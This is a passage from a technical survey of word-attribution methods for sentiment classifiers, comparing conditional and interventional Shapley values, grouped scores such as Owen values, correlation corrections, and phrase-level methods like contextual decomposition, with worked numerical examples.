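Conditional Shapley values also require a good estimate of the missing inputs for every possible set of known ones. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents EmSHAP, which trains a single system for all these sets. One network assigns each combination of inputs an energy g, and exp(−g) is proportional to the combination's probability. Converting exp(−g) to a probability means dividing by its total over all possible replacements for the missing inputs, which is usually too much to compute. EmSHAP therefore estimates the total from a weighted sample of likely replacements, proposed by a second, recurrent network that processes inputs one at a time. The share of hidden inputs rises during training, for example from 20% to 80%, so the system learns to fill in a few missing inputs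 or many.

For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, Lu and colleagues prove that the average error in v(S) is at most

√(π / 2K)

plus a small term for errors in the learned probabilities, where K is the number of sampled replacements. The first term is 0.13 for K = 100 and 0.013 for K = 10,000. The proof assumes that the model is a smooth function of its inputs, so it suits sensor readings better than words.

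A language model can fill the gaps in a text instead, but Kim and colleagues warn that BERT's predictions get worse when too many words are missing, because it was trained on texts with only some words masked. In half of the orders that a Shapley value averages over, more than half of the other words are missing, so BERT would often have to fill gaps in texts with too few words left.

### True to the model or true to the data

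Whether an unused input should ever get credit is the subject of a long dispute. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, named its two sides. The case for being true to the model, and so for interventional removal, runs as follows:

1. An attribution should explain how the model arrived at its output.
2. The output depends only on the values that go into the model, and one can set each of them separately, however correlated they are in the world.
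3. The contribution of an input is therefore the effect of changing that input alone.
4. Changing an input that the model ignores has no effect, so its score should be 0.

Premise 2 comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, which distinguishes a model's inputs from the real things they describe. A developer can, for example, run the classifier on "hidden" without "gem".

The case for being true to the data, and so for conditional removal, starts from what the model has learned:

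1. A model's outputs are reliable only for inputs like those in its training data.
2. Interventional removal creates combinations that never occur. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driving licence.
3. Scores based on such combinations reflect behaviour that has no bearing on the model's actual use.
4. Replacements should therefore be ones that the remaining inputs make likely.

Sarpong and Commey attribute this position to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who added that interventional removal can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated inputs. Rozenfeld also associates this position with a 2020 paper by Frye and colleagues, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*.

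The second argument shows that interventional scores can be wrong about x₁, but it doesn't show that x₂ deserves 0.4. One could use only realistic replacements and still give no credit to inputs the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey describe such a compromise, which computes interventional values using only replacements that produce realistic inputs.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. He shows that, for two inputs, conditional Shapley values are the average of the scores under two causal assumptions. In the example, the scores are 1 and 0 if x₁ causes x₂, and 0.2 and 0.8 if x₂ causes x₁. The conditional values are therefore 0.6 and 0.4, even if neither input causes the other. He accepts that interventional removal relies on outputs for unusual inputs, but regards this as a practical problem that one can often reduce. His objection is convincing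 if 0.4 is meant to measure the effect of x₂ on the output, but weaker if it is meant to measure the information x₂ carries about the output.

People sometimes want that information. Kumar and colleagues cite work on indirect influence by Adler and colleagues, who examine whether a model uses one input as a proxy for another. In redlining, for example, lenders used a person's neighbourhood as a proxy for race. If a lending model ignores race but uses the neighbourhood, race would have an interventional score of 0 and, usually, a non-zero conditional score.

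Chen and colleagues compare credit risk modelling with biological discovery, find that a different value function performs better in each, and conclude that the right choice depends on the application. Interventional removal is the better default for a developer who wants to know which words a sentiment classifier responds to, while conditional removal suits studies of how reviewers write.

### Testing realistic replacements

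Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalization worked better on SST-2 than replacing words with either the padding token or the token for unknown words. They replaced up to 20% of each sentence's tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output. A smaller area means the output fell faster, which suggests that the words with high scores are the ones that matter. But they used BERT to choose the replacements in both the method and the test.

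Pham and colleagues repeated this test and added a version that deletes the top words. They also included ordinary leave-one-out by deletion, which the original comparison had omitted.

| How the method removes a word | Area when the test deletes words | Area when BERT replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| Padding token | 0.437 | 0.497 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 |
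| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 |

Input marginalization ranks best when the test replaces words using BERT and worst when the test deletes them, and the reverse is true of deletion. Each method does best in the test that removes words the way it does, so neither result establishes which is more faithful. Input marginalization also ranked above deletion when RoBERTa, another language model, supplied the replacements.

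Pham and colleagues then used tests that they considered free of this bias. When they removed the highest-scoring words and retrained the classifier, deletion was significantly better than input marginalization in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference. Deletion also agreed somewhat better with phrases that people had marked as important in SST, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.534 compared with 0.519. Input marginalization had higher precision but missed more of the marked words, as one would expect if predictable words get scores near zero. The scores of a method that explains the classifier should change substantially when the classifier's last layer is randomised. In this test, input marginalization's scores changed sign 62% of the time, compared with 71% for deletion.

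The agreement with people is the weakest evidence here, because a classifier does not have to use the words that people would. The randomisation test is stronger evidence, because it confirms what the formula implies about predictable words.

Pham and colleagues also questioned whether deleting a single word does enough harm to need a remedy. They measured how much deleting words lowers accuracy on SST, e-SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and MultiRC (reading comprehension).

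| Removal | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 points | 4.92 points | 1.10 points |
| One token replaced using BERT | 2.20 points | 4.86 points | 0.24 points |
| Many tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 points | 25.74 points | 17.85 points |

The SST classifier's accuracy on intact sentences was 87.83%, so deleting one word usually leaves a correct prediction correct. These figures are only a rough guide to the harm from unnatural text. Part of each drop comes from losing an important word, which an attribution method should detect. BERT also guesses the missing word correctly in about half of SST cases, restoring the original sentence and keeping the second row low. A deletion can also distort the probability without changing the predicted class, as in the comma example.

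### Replacing many words at once

LIME deletes about half of a text's words on average, so realistic replacements could help it more. Pham and colleagues tested a version of LIME in which BERT fills every gap with its most likely word. This version did slightly but consistently better than standard LIME in the tests with retraining, but it agreed slightly less with people's markings, with an F1 score of 0.557 compared with 0.568.

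*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps left by missing words. It produces exactly one text for each pattern of missing words and leaves all other words unchanged. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets the language model paraphrase freely, so several things change at once and the regression cannot isolate which of them affected the output.

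LIME-LLM uses 20 texts per explanation. The language model must fill in the missing words so that half of the texts keep the predicted class and the other half push the prediction towards another class. For the second half, the prompt forbids synonyms for important missing words. Without that rule, the language model tended to replace "terrible" with "poor" when a word like "great" was needed.

Banning synonyms counteracts the tendency to give predictable words too little credit, because "wonderful" can no longer replace "great". But the replacements then depend on an instruction about the class as well as on the context. When the goal is to change the prediction, the method is also more likely to mask words that already have high attribution scores. These words will tend to be missing from the texts that the language model has made negative, so the regression may confirm scores that were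 already wrong.

On 50 SST-2 sentences, the probability of ranking a word that people had marked as important above an unmarked one was 0.681 for LIME-LLM, 0.665 for integrated gradients, 0.510 for standard LIME and 0.439 for LLiMe. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, LIME-LLM's score fell to 0.578. Standard LIME did no better than chance here, but it agreed with people better than leave-one-out did in Pham and colleagues' experiments, so the results probably depend heavily on the set-up. SST sentences have about 20 tokens, so LIME-LLM estimates roughly as many slopes as it has texts. All these figures measure agreement with people, so they don't show that LIME-LLM is more faithful to the classifier.

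### Models that have learned from masked text

Developers can train the model on masked text instead of making the replacement realistic. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring masked words. During training, they mask each token with probability t, which varies from 0 (intact text) to 1 (fully masked text), so text with missing words is a normal input. A word's score is the change in the logit when a mask replaces the word, as in leave-one-out.

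Madsen and colleagues call an intervention valid if it produces the kind of input the model was trained on. By this standard, masking a word is valid for Steerling-8B but not for an ordinary classifier that has never seen a mask. Steerling-8B generates text and does not classify sentiment, but the paper notes that Madsen and others applied the same idea in 2024 when fine-tuning existing models, which is how most sentiment classifiers are made. The method requires training the model with masks, so it cannot repair the scores of a finished classifier.

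Training with masks makes the output for an incomplete text more meaningful, but it doesn't remove redundancy between words. If training succeeds, a classifier trained to predict the label from randomly masked reviews will output the probability of "positive" given the visible words. For "The movie is ___. I really liked it", that probability is high, since most such reviews are positive. Masking "great" would therefore barely change the output, so the word would get a low score, much as with resampling.

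The same kind of training also changes the dispute about unused inputs. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a model learns to predict x₁ while either input may be masked. When only x₂ is available, the model's best output is 0.8, so with masks as the baseline the Shapley values are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂. These are the conditional values, but here they are also true to the model, because it uses x₂ whenever x₁ is missing.

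## Scoring similar words as a group

Shapley values divide the credit for a judgement among all the words that express it, so readers have to work out which scores belong together. One alternative is to group the words first, score each group as a unit and, if needed, divide that score among the group's words. Another approach scores each word separately but corrects the score for the word's correlation with other words.

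Researchers have developed these methods mostly for tables of numbers, such as house prices and sensor readings, so it isn't clear how well they work for text. To compare them, suppose a review contains "great", "wonderful" and "funny", and v = 1 if at least one of the three is present and 0 otherwise. Each word comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓.

### One score for the whole group

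Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat each group as a single player whose members always join together. With m groups, the score of group G is

φ(G) = Σ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! · [v(T ∪ G) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over all collections T of other groups and |T| is the number of groups in T. If "great" and "wonderful" form one group and "funny" another, each group comes first in half of the orders and scores ½.

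Adding up the Shapley values of "great" and "wonderful" gives ⅔ instead, because when the words join separately, a judgement stated twice has two chances to come first. Jullum and colleagues proved that the two calculations agree if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They need independence because they use conditional removal; with masks, the first condition is enough. In the earlier dilution example, where three synonyms jointly add 0.9 and "funny" adds 0.4, both calculations therefore give the synonyms 0.9 as a group.

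Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum of single-word Shapley values to a score calculated for the group directly, and the sum takes longer to compute. For a 120-word review in 10 groups, calculating the group scores exactly takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs of the classifier, compared with about 10³⁶ for the single words. But the sum has one practical advantage, which is that the single-word values all come from the same game, so a reader can add them up in any grouping. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dimensions of Power* that each grouping defines a different game, so group scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) sums the single-word values by group, and notes that a group can be among the ten most important even if none of its members is.

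Grouping can also correct leave-one-out scores, but only if the group contains every word that could replace the others. Removing "great" and "wonderful" together leaves the output at 1 because "funny" remains, so this group scores 0. The group of all three words scores 1.

### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping inputs either by type or by statistical dependence. They say there is no gold standard, and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may help. Words can be grouped by meaning, using embeddings or a lexicon (a list of words that people have sorted by meaning or sentiment), or by dependence, using correlations in a corpus.

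Embedding clusters depend on a similarity threshold. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.8 between "great" and "wonderful", 0.6 between "wonderful" and "funny", and 0.4 between "great" and "funny". A simple procedure links every pair above the threshold and groups words that are linked directly or through other words. A threshold of 0.7 groups only "great" and "wonderful". A threshold of 0.5 groups all three, because "great" and "funny" are both linked to "wonderful", even though their similarity to each other is below the threshold. Embeddings can also put words of opposite sentiment in one group, since such words often fit the same contexts.

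Grouping words with a sentiment lexicon avoids mixing praise with criticism, because the lexicon lists them separately. But if it has only these two categories, the explanation has only two numbers, one for all the praise and one for all the criticism. A thesaurus gives finer groups. Neither accounts for context, so "great" is grouped with praise even in "not great", and neither includes words like "Spielberg" that a classifier has learned to treat as praise.

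Correlation in a corpus identifies words that occur together, but synonyms may not occur together. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* clusters inputs by a dissimilarity that is 0 for a perfect correlation, positive or negative, and 1 for independent inputs. One minus the absolute correlation is one such measure. If "superb" occurs in 50 of 1,000 reviews, "excellent" occurs in 100, and the two never share a review, their correlation is −0.08. Their dissimilarity is then 0.92, so the procedure would treat them as nearly unrelated. "Hidden" and "gem", which always occur together in the earlier example, have a dissimilarity of 0.

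None of these procedures uses the classifier's output, so they cannot identify which words are redundant for it. Doing so would require measuring how the words interact in the classifier.

### Dividing a group's score with the Owen value

The Owen value, which Owen introduced in 1977, gives each word its own score while respecting the groups. It averages a word's credit over a restricted set of orders. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, only orders in which the members of each group follow one another directly count. With "great" and "wonderful" in one group and "funny" in another, four of the six orders remain:

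- "great", "wonderful", "funny"
- "wonderful", "great", "funny"
- "funny", "great", "wonderful"
- "funny", "wonderful", "great"

The first word in each order raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Across the four orders, "great" and "wonderful" each come first once and "funny" comes first twice, so the Owen values are ¼, ¼ and ½. In the two excluded orders, "funny" separates the other two words. "Great" comes first in one and "wonderful" in the other, so excluding these orders raises the share of "funny".

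In general, for a word i in a group G with g members, when there are m groups in total, the Owen value is

ωᵢ = Σ Σ [|T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m!] · [|K|! (g − |K| − 1)! / g!] · [v(T ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ K)].

The outer sum runs over collections T of other groups, and the inner sum over sets K of other words in G. The first weight is the same as in the group score, and the second is an ordinary Shapley weight within the group. For "great", the output changes only if T and K are both empty. Both weights are then ½, which gives ¼. For "funny", the only word in its group, the weights are ½ and 1.

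The scores of a group's members always add up to the group score. *Dimensions of Power* confirms that Owen values satisfy efficiency and give 0 to a word that never changes the output. Owen values equal Shapley values if every word is its own group. The following table shows how the choice of groups affects the example.

| Groups | "great" | "wonderful" | "funny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separate | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
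| "great" and "wonderful" together | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| "wonderful" and "funny" together | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| All three together | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

With the embedding similarities above, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.5 changes the score of "funny" from ⅓ to ½ and back to ⅓.

Computing Owen values takes fewer combinations of words than computing Shapley values, but the number is still large. If a 120-word review has 12 groups of 10 words, the formula for one word has 2¹¹ × 2⁹ terms, or about a million. Sampling from the permitted orders can also provide estimates of the scores.

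Groups can contain smaller groups. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the Owen value to several levels for images, where pixels belong to regions and regions to larger regions. In a review, "great" and "wonderful" could form a synonym group, which could then join "funny" in a larger group for praise. The scores in the example would still be ¼, ¼ and ½, because the two synonyms would still have to be added consecutively.

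### Whether "funny" deserves the larger share

The argument for giving "funny" ½ is that the reviewer makes two points, that the film is good and that it is funny. Either point alone would produce the full output, so they should get equal credit however many words the reviewer uses for each. If the reviewer also called the film "lovely", and this word joined the first group, "funny" would still get ½, but its Shapley value would fall to ¼.

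The same property helps with the objection that Kumar and colleagues raised about duplicate features. In the earlier example with "moving", "great" and "wonderful", adding "wonderful" lowered the Shapley value of "moving" from 0.40 to 0.33. If "great" and "wonderful" form a group, "moving" keeps its 0.40 and the other two get 0.30 each.

The argument against grouping is that the three words are interchangeable in the value function, since each is sufficient alone and deleting any one changes nothing. "Funny" gets twice as much credit as "great" only because of how the analyst grouped the words, and a different grouping in the table gives "great" the larger share. Owen values thus violate the symmetry axiom for words in different groups. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) lists a replacement, component symmetry, among the five properties that uniquely determine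 the Owen value. Under component symmetry, two groups that contribute equally get equal scores.

The score of ½ therefore reasonably describes the points in the review, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier relies more on "funny" than on "great". If words are grouped because the classifier treats them as interchangeable, all three belong in one group and each gets ⅓.

Owen values also don't undo dilution. In the dilution example, grouping the synonyms still gives them 0.3 each, so each ranks below "funny". The synonyms rank first only when they are scored as a group, at 0.9.

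### Correcting each word for its correlations

Basu and Maji (2020), in *Multicollinearity Correction and Combined Feature Effect in Shapley Values*, want an input to keep its full score when a correlated input is present. To score input j, they change every other input k that comes before it in the order to

x′ₖ = xₖ − [cov(xⱼ, xₖ) / var(xⱼ)] · xⱼ,

which removes its correlation with input j across the dataset. The inputs that come later in the order take their values from a randomly chosen example. The credit of input j is the change in output when its value changes from the one in the random example to its actual one. The method averages this credit over many random orders and examples.

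Basu and Maji tested the correction by adding a nearly exact copy of one input to a house-price dataset with 331 inputs. In a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, the input's ordinary Shapley value was −273 without the copy. With the copy added, the two scored −138 and −137. The correction changed these scores to −276 and −275, close to the original. In a second test with real inputs, the correction raised the score of first-floor area, which had a correlation of 0.82 with basement area, from 1,699 to 2,933.

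The corrected scores no longer add up to the output, because two copies of an input each get the full amount. Basu and Maji therefore calculate a pair's score separately, removing the correlation between all other inputs and both members of the pair.

The method was tested on house prices and credit-card defaults but not on text. It assumes numeric inputs with linear correlations. Word counts are numbers, so the correction could be applied to a bag-of-words classifier that computes min(1, x₁ + x₂). If the two words always occur together once each, the fraction in the formula is 1. When the second word is scored, the correction lowers the count of the first from 1 to 0, so the second word gets full credit even if it comes last. Each word then scores 1 instead of ½.

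The correction has almost no effect for synonyms that rarely occur together. With the counts for "superb" and "excellent" above, scoring "superb" in a new review that contains both words would change the count of "excellent" from 1 to 1.105. If either word is enough for the full output, "superb" still adds nothing when it is added after "excellent", and its score stays at ½. A transformer that reads whole tokens also could not process the corrected input, because a word cannot occur 1.105 times in a text.

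The correction has no effect in a linear classifier, because the corrected inputs have the same values before and after input j changes, so their contributions cancel. One benefit is that "gem" still scores 0 in the classifier that puts all its weight on "hidden".

### Disentangled Feature Importance

Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI), the method of Du and colleagues that measures importance after transforming the inputs into independent components, can give credit to an unused word. Its score for input l is

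Σⱼ E[Var(η(Z) | Z₋ⱼ) · (∂Sₗ/∂zⱼ)²].

Here Z is the set of independent components, Z₋ⱼ is all the components except j, and η(Z) is the best prediction of the outcome from the components. Sₗ(Z) is the expected value of input l given the components. For each component, the first factor measures how much the prediction varies when only that component varies, and the second measures how strongly input l changes with that component.

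For the earlier model f = x₁, whose two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, this reduces to Genizi's formula. Each input takes 0.8 of its variance from its own component and 0.2 from the other's. Since the output is x₁, the components have importances of 0.8 and 0.2. The scores are therefore

x₁: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

x₂: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32,

although the model ignores x₂.

The result also depends on how the analyst constructs the components. Suppose "hidden" and "gem" always occur together and their weights add up to 1.2. With inputs scaled to a variance of 1, the logit has a variance of 1.2² = 1.44. Genizi's formula gives each word half of this, 0.72, in the limit of perfect correlation. But Du and colleagues also consider a case where one component carries all the shared information and the other is unrelated noise, and each word then gets the full 1.44. They accept this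 dependence and describe DFI as a family of measures, for which the analyst has to choose the transformation in advance.

The DFI paper uses text only as motivation. It argues that measures of what each input adds to the others may treat words that are predictable from other words as redundant, even when they carry part of the signal. It tests DFI on simulated data and on data about HIV-1 resistance to neutralising antibodies. A vocabulary of thousands of words, most of them absent from any given review, would probably be much harder to handle, because DFI has to estimate the transformation from the joint distribution of all inputs.

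### ExCIR and BLOCKCIR

Sengupta and colleagues introduce ExCIR, short for "Explainability through Correlation Impact Ratio", along with a version for groups called BLOCKCIR. ExCIR ranks inputs over a whole dataset by how consistently they rise and fall with the model's output. It uses outputs the model has already produced and never removes a word:

1. Centre each input and the output by subtracting its mid-mean, the average of the lower and upper quartiles: m(a) = ½ (Q₀.₂₅(a) + Q₀.₇₅(a)). This limits the influence of extreme values.
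2. For each text i and word j, multiply the two centred values to get the co-movement pᵢⱼ = x̃ᵢⱼ ỹᵢ. It is positive if both values are above or both are below their centres.
3. Add up the co-movements over all texts to get Nⱼ, and add up their absolute values to get Dⱼ.
4. Calculate the score, CIRⱼ = ½ (1 + Nⱼ / Dⱼ).

The score is 1 if all co-movement is positive, 0 if all of it is negative, and ½ if the two balance. Suppose "superb" occurs once in each of 50 reviews out of 1,000. Both of its quartiles are 0, so centring leaves its counts unchanged. If the centred output is +2 in 45 of these reviews and −2 in the other 5, then N = 80, D = 100 and the score is 0.90. A word that occurs in only one positive review and nowhere else has N = D and scores 1. Rare words can therefore fill the top of the ranking unless the developer leaves them out first.

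For a group G, BLOCKCIR adds up the members' co-movements in each text to get pᵢG, and their absolute values to get uᵢG. With sᵢG = 1 if pᵢG is zero or positive and 0 otherwise, Sengupta and colleagues' equation 3 defines the score as

CIR(G) = Σ sᵢG uᵢG / Σ uᵢG = ½ (1 + Σ pᵢG / Σ uᵢG).

The two forms can differ. For example, if the group's two words have co-movements of 2 and −1 in a single text, then p = 1, u = 3 and s = 1. The first form gives 3/3 = 1, while the second gives ½ (1 + ⅓) = ⅔. The forms are always equal if all the members' co-movements have the same sign within each text. With mixed signs they usually differ, although the differences can cancel across texts. The paper's algorithm uses the second form.

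This error matters less for text than for sensor data. If every word in a group occurs in less than a quarter of the texts, their centred counts are all zero or positive, so within one text their co-movements have the same sign as the output. The signs can differ if the group contains a more common word, because its absence counts as a negative value.

In the second form, the group's totals are the sums of its members' N and D. The group score is therefore an average of the members' scores, weighted by D. If "excellent" has a score of 0.70 and D = 200, the group with "superb" scores

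(100 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.70) / 300 = 0.77.

The group would score 0.77 whether its two words always or never appear in the same review, and whether or not the classifier treats them as redundant. BLOCKCIR prevents one judgement from taking several places in a ranking, but it does not measure the words' joint effect.

ExCIR also doesn't show whether the classifier uses a word. If "hidden" and "gem" always occur together, they get identical scores even when the classifier puts all the weight on "hidden" and deleting "gem" wouldn't change its output. Sengupta and colleagues warn that ExCIR explains associations, not causes.

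The only text data in the ExCIR tests were posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection, which a logistic regression sorted into two topics using TF-IDF values. With 20% of the posts, ExCIR ranked the words almost exactly as it did with all of them (agreement of 0.997) and ran about 8.7 times as fast. This shows that the ranking is stable, but it could still put the wrong words first. The only example of grouping used synthetic gene data. Across the classification datasets, predictions using only ExCIR's eight top-ranked inputs had an average accuracy of 0.622, the lowest of seven methods. The best method reached 0.769.

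A follow-up by Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, defines the score differently:

n [(x̄ − m)² + (ȳ − m)²] / [Σ(xᵢ − m)² + Σ(yᵢ − m)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the means of the input and the output over n texts, and m is halfway between them. As printed, this formula cannot measure co-movement, because shuffling the outputs among the texts leaves it unchanged. An input identical to the output would score 0, although the paper says that perfect alignment gives 1. The new BlockCIR replaces a group with the weighted average of its members that correlates best with the output, then applies the same formula. The text example is again about topics, with "game", "team" and "season" as the leading words for a document about sport.

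### What a group score can hide

The main objection to group scores is that they don't show which words in the group the model used. In "a hidden gem", the group of "hidden" and "gem" scores 1.2 for all three of the earlier logistic regressions, whether the weight is on "hidden", "gem" or both. The group score is therefore more stable than the word scores when a developer retrains the classifier. But the three classifiers give "a gem of a film" logits of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and readers can't predict this difference from the group score.

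Jullum and colleagues concede that grouping may hide the contribution of a single input, but argue that with many inputs the benefits far outweigh the risk of oversimplifying. Their argument is more convincing for thousands of inputs than for a short review, where a reader could look at every word. A better reply is that a developer can do both, by reporting the group score and then running the classifier with each member of the group alone. For "hidden" and "gem", this takes two extra runs and shows how much each word contributes.

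Checking each word's score matters most when a group's members have opposite effects or don't belong together. If one word adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 1, a group score of 1 hides their opposite effects. And if a developer clusters a classifier's own embeddings, "Spielberg" may end up in a group with "wonderful", because training can move a name's embedding towards those of the words of praise it occurs with. The group's high score would then look like a sensible response to praise, and the developer would miss the classifier's reliance on the name. Groups from a lexicon would leave "Spielberg" on its own, so the developer could see its score.

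## How nearby words share credit

The layers of a neural sentiment classifier combine each word with the words around it, so the classifier rarely evaluates a word on its own. If the network only moves information about "great" to the position of the next word, "great" is still responsible for the prediction. But in "not bad", neither word expresses the praise alone, so no division of credit between the two fully describes their combined effect.

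### How information moves between positions

Convolutional networks read words in short windows. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) explained a film-review classifier whose windows are three words wide, so a detector that responds to "a great film" responds to all three words at once. Attention layers in a transformer mix information over longer distances. They give each position a weighted average of vectors from the whole text, so the vector for "film" may contain much of the information about "great". Tokenisers also split words into fragments, and removing only "un" from "unwatchable" turns a complaint into praise.

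A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, updates a state at each word. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, write the update as

hₜ = αₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + h̃ₜ,

where hₜ is the state after word t, αₜ is the share of the previous state that the network keeps, h̃ₜ is what it adds, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose the state is a single number that also serves as the logit, and the network keeps half of it at each word. In "great film", "great" adds 2 and "film" adds 0, so the state is 2 after the first word and 1 after the second.

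Crediting each word with the change in the state would give "great" 2 and "film" −1. "Film" gets a negative score only because the network has discarded half of what "great" added. The paper's method, REAT, instead credits each word with the part of its addition that remains at the end, which gives "great" 1 and "film" 0.

REAT also scores phrases, always as the sum of their words' scores. In the paper's example, "not dislike", the effect of combining the words tends to count toward the score for "dislike", because the network can combine them only when it reaches the second word.

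Leave-one-out and integrated gradients measure the effect of changing an input word, regardless of where the network stores information about that word. They therefore avoid the error with "film", but they cannot avoid the difficulty with "not dislike".

### When no single word carries the sentiment

Suppose a classifier has these values for "not bad":

| Words present | v |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
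| "not" only | 0 |
| "bad" only | −1 |
| both | 1 |

In "not bad", leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 2 and "bad" a score of 1, while their Shapley values are 1 and 0. Neither pair of scores shows that "bad" has a negative effect alone and a positive effect after "not". The words' separate effects add up to −1, but their joint effect is 1, so their interaction contributes 2.

A developer can distinguish composition from mixing by running the classifier on the phrase and on each of its parts. For "great film", the effect of the phrase equals the sum of the parts' effects, no matter how the network moves information between positions. For "not bad", the effect of the phrase is larger than the sum. For redundant words such as "great" and "wonderful", the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

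A phrase can be redundant even when its individual words are not. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives the example of a review in which "engrossing" and "never boring" jointly support a positive prediction. If "engrossing" is enough on its own, deleting "never boring" changes little. But deleting only "never" leaves "boring", which could lower the output considerably. "Never" would then have a high leave-one-out score even though the whole phrase is redundant.

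### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition (CD) to score a phrase by the part of an LSTM's output that comes from the phrase alone:

1. Choose a phrase. Split each state of the network into β, the part due to the phrase alone, and γ, the part that involves other words. Both start at 0.
2. At each word, write the value of each gate as a sum of contributions from the current word, β, γ and a constant.
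3. Multiply out the products between gates and the values they control. Terms that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a constant, go to β. All other terms go to γ.
4. Continue to the end of the text, then multiply the final β by the output weights. The result is the phrase's contribution to the logit.

Step 2 needs a rule for dividing the output of a nonlinear function. CD averages over the orders in which the contributions could arrive, as a Shapley value does. For two contributions y₁ and y₂ to the function tanh, which levels off at 1 and −1, the first gets

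½ · [tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)].

If y₁ comes from the phrase and equals 1, it gets a credit of 0.76 when y₂ is 0, but only 0.48 when y₂ is also 1. Other words can therefore lower a phrase's score by supporting the same judgement. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) object to CD for this reason in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, since β is supposed to represent the phrase alone.

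Murdoch and colleagues claim that earlier methods mix information about the whole document into the scores of single words. In "used to be my favorite", those methods gave "favorite" a neutral or negative score, although its weight in a logistic regression was in the 93rd percentile. Their own method, contextual decomposition (CD), scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

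The researchers also searched SST for phrases that make up one to two thirds of a review and have the opposite sentiment to the full review. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. CD scored 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

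These results support the claim, but such scores are not necessarily wrong. If deleting "favorite" makes the output less negative, a negative leave-one-out score correctly describes the effect of that deletion. CD is designed to measure something else, which is what a phrase contributes apart from its context. The test favours CD because the phrase's own sentiment counts as the correct answer.

### Shapley values from neighbouring words

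L-Shapley and C-Shapley, the two methods of Chen, Song and colleagues, reduce the computation needed for Shapley values by scoring each word with at most k neighbours on each side and masking the rest of the text. The paper's example is "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." With k = 2, the neighbourhood of "not" is "It is not heartwarming or".

L-Shapley ("local") applies the Shapley formula to this neighbourhood. It uses all 16 subsets that contain "not", including odd ones such as "It not heartwarming". C-Shapley ("connected") uses only the nine unbroken sequences that contain "not", such as "not heartwarming". The full Shapley value would use 256 subsets of the nine-word text.

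The C-Shapley score of word i is

Σ 2 / (|U| (|U| + 1)(|U| + 2)) · [v(U) − v(U without i)],

where the sum runs over the unbroken sequences U. With k = 2 the nine weights add up to only 0.64, because the rest of the weight belongs to longer sequences. A word that always adds 1 to the output therefore scores 0.64 instead of 1.

Computing L-Shapley scores for a text of n words takes 2²ᵏn runs of the classifier, while the number of runs for C-Shapley grows with k²n. For a 120-word review with k = 5, L-Shapley takes 122,880 runs and C-Shapley takes at most 8,640, compared with about 10³⁶ for exact Shapley values.

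In the experiments, each method was limited to four runs of the classifier per word. This restricted L-Shapley to one neighbour on each side, while a regression-based version of C-Shapley could use sequences of up to four words. The researchers masked the highest-scoring words and measured how far the output fell. L-Shapley did best on the film-review classifier with three-word windows. On an LSTM that sorted questions by topic, C-Shapley did best and L-Shapley did poorly, probably because the LSTM relied on longer phrases.

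### A synonym two sentences away

Chen, Song and colleagues prove that the average error is at most 4ε for L-Shapley and 6ε for C-Shapley, where ε limits how much distant words reveal about the word being scored. This limit must hold both when only nearby words are known and when the classifier's output is known as well. For C-Shapley, it must also hold for words separated from the sequence by a gap.

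A distant synonym can satisfy the first requirement and violate the second. Suppose "great" and "wonderful" are two sentences apart, each occurs independently in half of all reviews, and the classifier predicts "positive" if at least one is present. Without the output, the presence of one word doesn't help predict the other. Once the output is known, the words become dependent, however far apart they are. Among reviews that the classifier rates as positive, "wonderful" occurs in every review without "great" but in only half of those with it.

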